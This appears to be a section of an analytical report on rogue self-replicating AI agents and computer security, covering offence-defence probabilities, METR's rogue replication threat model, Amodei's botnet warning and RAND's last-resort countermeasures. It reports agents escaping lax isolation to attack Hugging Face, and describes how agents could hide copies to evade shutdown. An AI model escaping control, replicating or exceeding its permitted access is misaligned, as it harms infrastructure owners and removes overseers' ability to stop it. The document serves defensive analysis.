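Segmentation would hold longer against a more capable AI. A correct default-deny rule blocks a superhuman agent as completely as it would have blocked WannaCry. However, the firewalls and routers that enforce these rules run software that can have flaws. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one machine. On an open network of 1,000 machines, it will almost certainly get in somewhere. If five firewalls control all the routes, the owner has far fewer machines to secure, and the chance that the agent finds a usable flaw in at least one of them is about 5%. For a better agent with a 20% chance per machine, that rises to 67%.

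An attacker can't reach a physically disconnected system by defeating software, so it has to rely on people. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, reached Iranian centrifuges on an isolated network, probably on USB sticks that workers carried in. An offline copy of important data is easier to protect than a factory, because it only needs to be connected when someone updates it or restores data from it.

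Limits on computing power most constrain the most capable models, which tend to need the most hardware. A model that takes up a terabyte needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 1,000 captured processors could hold no more than 76 copies of it. One copy can direct several agents, however, so there could be more agents than copies. A capable AI might also help to design a smaller model that does the same work, so a limit that is safe this year may be too high next year.

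### What happens when both sides improve

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders. The idea comes from the study of war, where a rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe with extending the idea to computer security when both sides increase their investment. Using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, they argued that growing investment favours attackers when both sides spend little and defenders when both spend a lot.

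As a simplified example, suppose a program has 20 serious flaws. An attacker and a defender search it separately, and each has a probability p of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it. The probability of that is p(1 − p) for each flaw.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
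|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

If both sides improve from 10% to 50%, the program becomes less safe even though the defender finds five times as many flaws. As both improve past 50%, the program becomes safer because the defender misses fewer and fewer flaws.

Nobody knows where most software stands on this scale. Claude Opus 4.6 led to less than a tenth as many fixes in Firefox as Claude Mythos Preview did two versions later, so the older model was probably near the top row. If that is typical, better models could make ordinary software more dangerous for a while before they make it safer.

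Defenders get the benefit at the bottom of the table only if they keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies will invest in defence. If the defender stays at 50% while the attacker reaches 99%, the attacker has about ten usable flaws.

### Why defenders might keep up

Defenders control the network that an attacker has to work in. They decide which programs can run, which machines can connect and who has permission to do what, and they can change all of this while an intruder is inside. But configuring a network well takes skill that most organisations can't afford. Lohn suggests that widely available expert AI could give a small organisation the same quality of defence as a large company. The small organisation might even become the harder target, because it has fewer systems to attack.

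Defenders can also eliminate whole classes of flaw from their code, leaving even a much more capable attacker none of that kind to exploit. Many serious weaknesses come from mistakes in how a program handles memory, and some programming languages prevent nearly all of these mistakes. Google began writing new parts of its Android system in such languages, and reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

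A self-propagating agent has a harder time staying hidden than a spy with one target, because it has to avoid detection on every host it enters. Suppose each break-in has to get past five separate defences, and the agent has a 90% chance of passing each one without an alarm. It would complete one break-in undetected 59% of the time, but ten in a row only 0.5% of the time. Lohn notes that defenders share what they learn, often automatically, so one alarm can help protect many other networks. The defenders' advantage shrinks quickly as the agent improves. With a 99% chance at each defence, it would complete all ten break-ins undetected about 60% of the time.

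Hardening a network also works regardless of who sent the agent. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that defences able to stop a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would also stop one used by a criminal or a hostile state.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, recommends that organisations first patch the important flaws that the newest models have revealed, then install AI defences that watch continuously for new ones. It calls on every business that uses software to strengthen its defences within months if possible. That is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but slow progress on patches for open-source software suggests that many organisations will miss the deadline.

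### Why they might not

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that offence has the advantage because an attacker needs only one way in and many organisations struggle with even basic security. It also warns of "flash attacks" that compromise a system within minutes, before people can respond. Lohn reports a common view that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time. He also quotes Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that the team put in the time to know a network better than its designers did. An AI could study thousands of networks that closely at once.

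Lohn observes that even a fast attacker's campaign remains slow if any necessary stage is slow. Suppose a break-in takes 30 days, including 20 spent waiting for an administrator to log in. An AI that does everything else 100 times faster still needs just over 20 days. But a self-propagating agent can attack other machines while it waits, so this delay protects a single target much better than it protects the internet as a whole.

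People can be deceived, whatever software they use. In 2024 an engineer named Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had added the back door after spending more than two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer. A patient AI could attempt the same with hundreds of projects, and defenders can't count on someone noticing every time.

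Attackers can also target defensive software. In March 2004, a worm called Witty spread through a flaw in firewall products made by Internet Security Systems, so its victims were machines whose owners had tried to protect them. It reached most of its roughly 12,000 victims within 45 minutes and damaged the data on their disks. An AI defender that controlled every machine in a company would be a far more valuable target.

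Old systems are the hardest problem to solve. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* reports that schools, hospitals and water systems may need years to patch their software and build defences. Better AI can speed up this work, but it can't supply a missing patch when the manufacturer has gone bankrupt.

Lohn reviews nine arguments that computer security favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and declines to give a single answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also leaves the question open. The arguments conflict less if they apply to different system owners. Most of the arguments that security favours defenders describe organisations that know their systems and keep improving them, while most of the others describe neglected systems.

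### Could anyone find all the copies?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examined what might happen if AI agents escaped human control, earned money, bought or rented computing power and ran more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to these agents reaching large numbers. It thought they could avoid a general shutdown by spreading over many small, hidden groups of processors, so that finding one group would not reveal the rest.

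Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, told Gulf News about a similar route. An agent could arrange to run on a cloud company's machines, where its original developer could not switch it off. The cloud company might see only a paying customer.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied in the same report that this is "completely unrealistic" for today's best models, because they need huge data centres and few places could host them. He said he would take the fear more seriously if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate on other systems. The Palisade and Toronto experiments had already partly shown this in practice, but with small models. Thickstun's objection is therefore still reasonable for the most capable AI, but much less so for the kind of agent a criminal could build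 now.

Defenders could also look for the copies by tracing payments. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, 1,000 rented processors would cost about $17.5 million a year. An agent would have to keep earning or stealing that much, and the payments would leave records. If it stole the use of processors instead, there would be no rental payments to trace, but the owners might notice the loss.

Shutting down most of the copies would only delay their spread. If defenders shut down 90% of them, the rest would have to double about 3.3 times to return to the earlier number. That would take little more than three days at the Toronto agent's early growth rate on the logistic curve, or more than three months if the agent had to pay for its growth from earnings and doubled its computing power each month. Slower growth would also let investigators trace more copies between shutdowns.

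### Amodei's warning

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to the first part of a three-part plan. His argument started from the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of that kind could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

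Security specialists objected at once. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called such a takeover nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet consists of many separate networks running different technology, and Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how to get from concept to reality.

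Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that the running costs of a swarm of agents provide "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." An ordinary botnet costs its operators little once it has infected its devices, but a swarm keeps needing models and computing power. A company that sells access to a model can cut the swarm off, and a swarm that uses a downloaded model still needs processors to run it.

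Other critics doubted that the July intrusion was a good starting point. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that OpenAI's isolation was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI on risk, called the case negligence. Both may be right about the cause, but better isolation at OpenAI would not stop a criminal from deliberately releasing an equally capable agent.

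The claim about damage is better supported than the claim about taking over the internet. Kimwolf had two million devices, about 0.01% of the world's roughly 20 billion connected devices, and could still flood websites around the world with traffic. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm could cause many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. NotPetya, a fixed-code worm, spread this way in 2017, starting from a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and Amodei's figure is at least 20 times that.

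Lee's leash also matters less if the AI doesn't have to copy itself to other machines. Sabin mentions that researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. A capable agent could likewise write a fast fixed-code worm and release it from a single machine. Cutting off the agent's processors would then be too late to stop the worm, although patches and filters would work on it as they do on other fixed-code worms.

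*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay responding to this debate, takes a position between Amodei and his critics. It argues that more capable agents could plausibly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that the evidence justifies urgent action despite the uncertainty. It also offers some reassurance, because agents began misbehaving while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. That gives defenders a chance to prepare, but they will lose it if agents get better at hiding.

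### RAND's three last resorts

If an AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe, governments might consider measures that would be absurd against an ordinary worm. Vermeer (2025) examines three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. He chose them because one country could in principle carry them out alone and quickly. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article on his work, explains that people often propose such measures without working out what they would involve.

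The most violent option is a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere. The pulse can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. In 1962, an American test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites.

Using electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions could do enormous harm without removing the AI. Coverage is a serious obstacle, because the fastest part of the pulse reaches only places with a direct line of sight to the explosion. From 400 kilometres up, that is about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering the whole planet would take at least 34 explosions even if no two areas overlapped. Some equipment would survive, and a copy of the AI that stopped because the power failed would still be on its disk when the power returned. Hospitals,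 water pumps and food distribution would fail, and a country beneath one of the explosions might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

A *global internet shutdown* would try to cut the connections between machines while leaving the machines intact. One way is to interfere with the gateway protocols that separate networks use to direct traffic to one another. This can work on a small scale. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered a handful of providers to disconnect, and most of the country was offline for about five days. But the internet joins more than 75,000 networks. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, a summary of the Vox article, reports that the number of cables and the internet's built-in redundancy could make a full disconnection practically impossible.

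Even a successful shutdown would stop only the spread between networks. Copies already running could continue and attack other machines on the same network. The shutdown would also make payments, hospital systems and much of the telephone network fail, and defenders would lose their usual means of sending out patches and talking to one another. A partial shutdown, planned in advance to cut off badly infected networks and leave emergency services connected, seems more useful than a global one.

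The remaining option is *specialised AI sent against the rogue one*. It might find and delete the copies, or occupy the processors they need. It would do less immediate damage than the other two options, and could in principle find copies faster than people. But it would have to enter machines around the world without their owners' permission, as the Welchia worm did in 2003, and it would need to be at least as good at this as the rogue AI. 112.ua adds that the rogue AI might turn the program to its own advantage and that the consequences could be unpredictable. A government would also have to build and test this very capable self-propagating agent in peacetime, and keep it from escaping or being stolen.

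Vermeer describes his examination as preliminary. On the evidence so far, none of the three is a dependable way to stop such an AI, and all would work better before it had spread widely. At that early stage, however, a government might not be frightened enough to use them. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), on autonomous weapons that attack computer networks, recommends less drastic preparation, including defensive AI and essential services that can keep working without computers. A hospital with paper records and a water plant with hand-operated valves can survive a long outage, whether an AI or a shutdown causes it. Lohn warns that both can lose this ability as automation spreads, because staff forget the manual methods and manufacturers stop fitting manual controls.

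### Whom would a government blame?

RAND has also rehearsed the decisions that would come before any last resort. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. Cooperation therefore depends on attribution, since a government can hardly ask China to help disconnect infected networks while preparing to retaliate against it. Many participants also thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that a rogue AI that had spread as widely as the one in the scenario might be nearly impossible to counter. They wanted faster analysis of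 AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis.

These are the opinions of people in a simulation, and the scenario began after the AI had spread, so the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or whether an earlier response would work. But the July intrusion suggests that the worry about attribution is realistic. OpenAI had the agents' own records, yet it did not learn that it was responsible until four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, which is enough time for an outbreak that doubles daily to grow sixteenfold.
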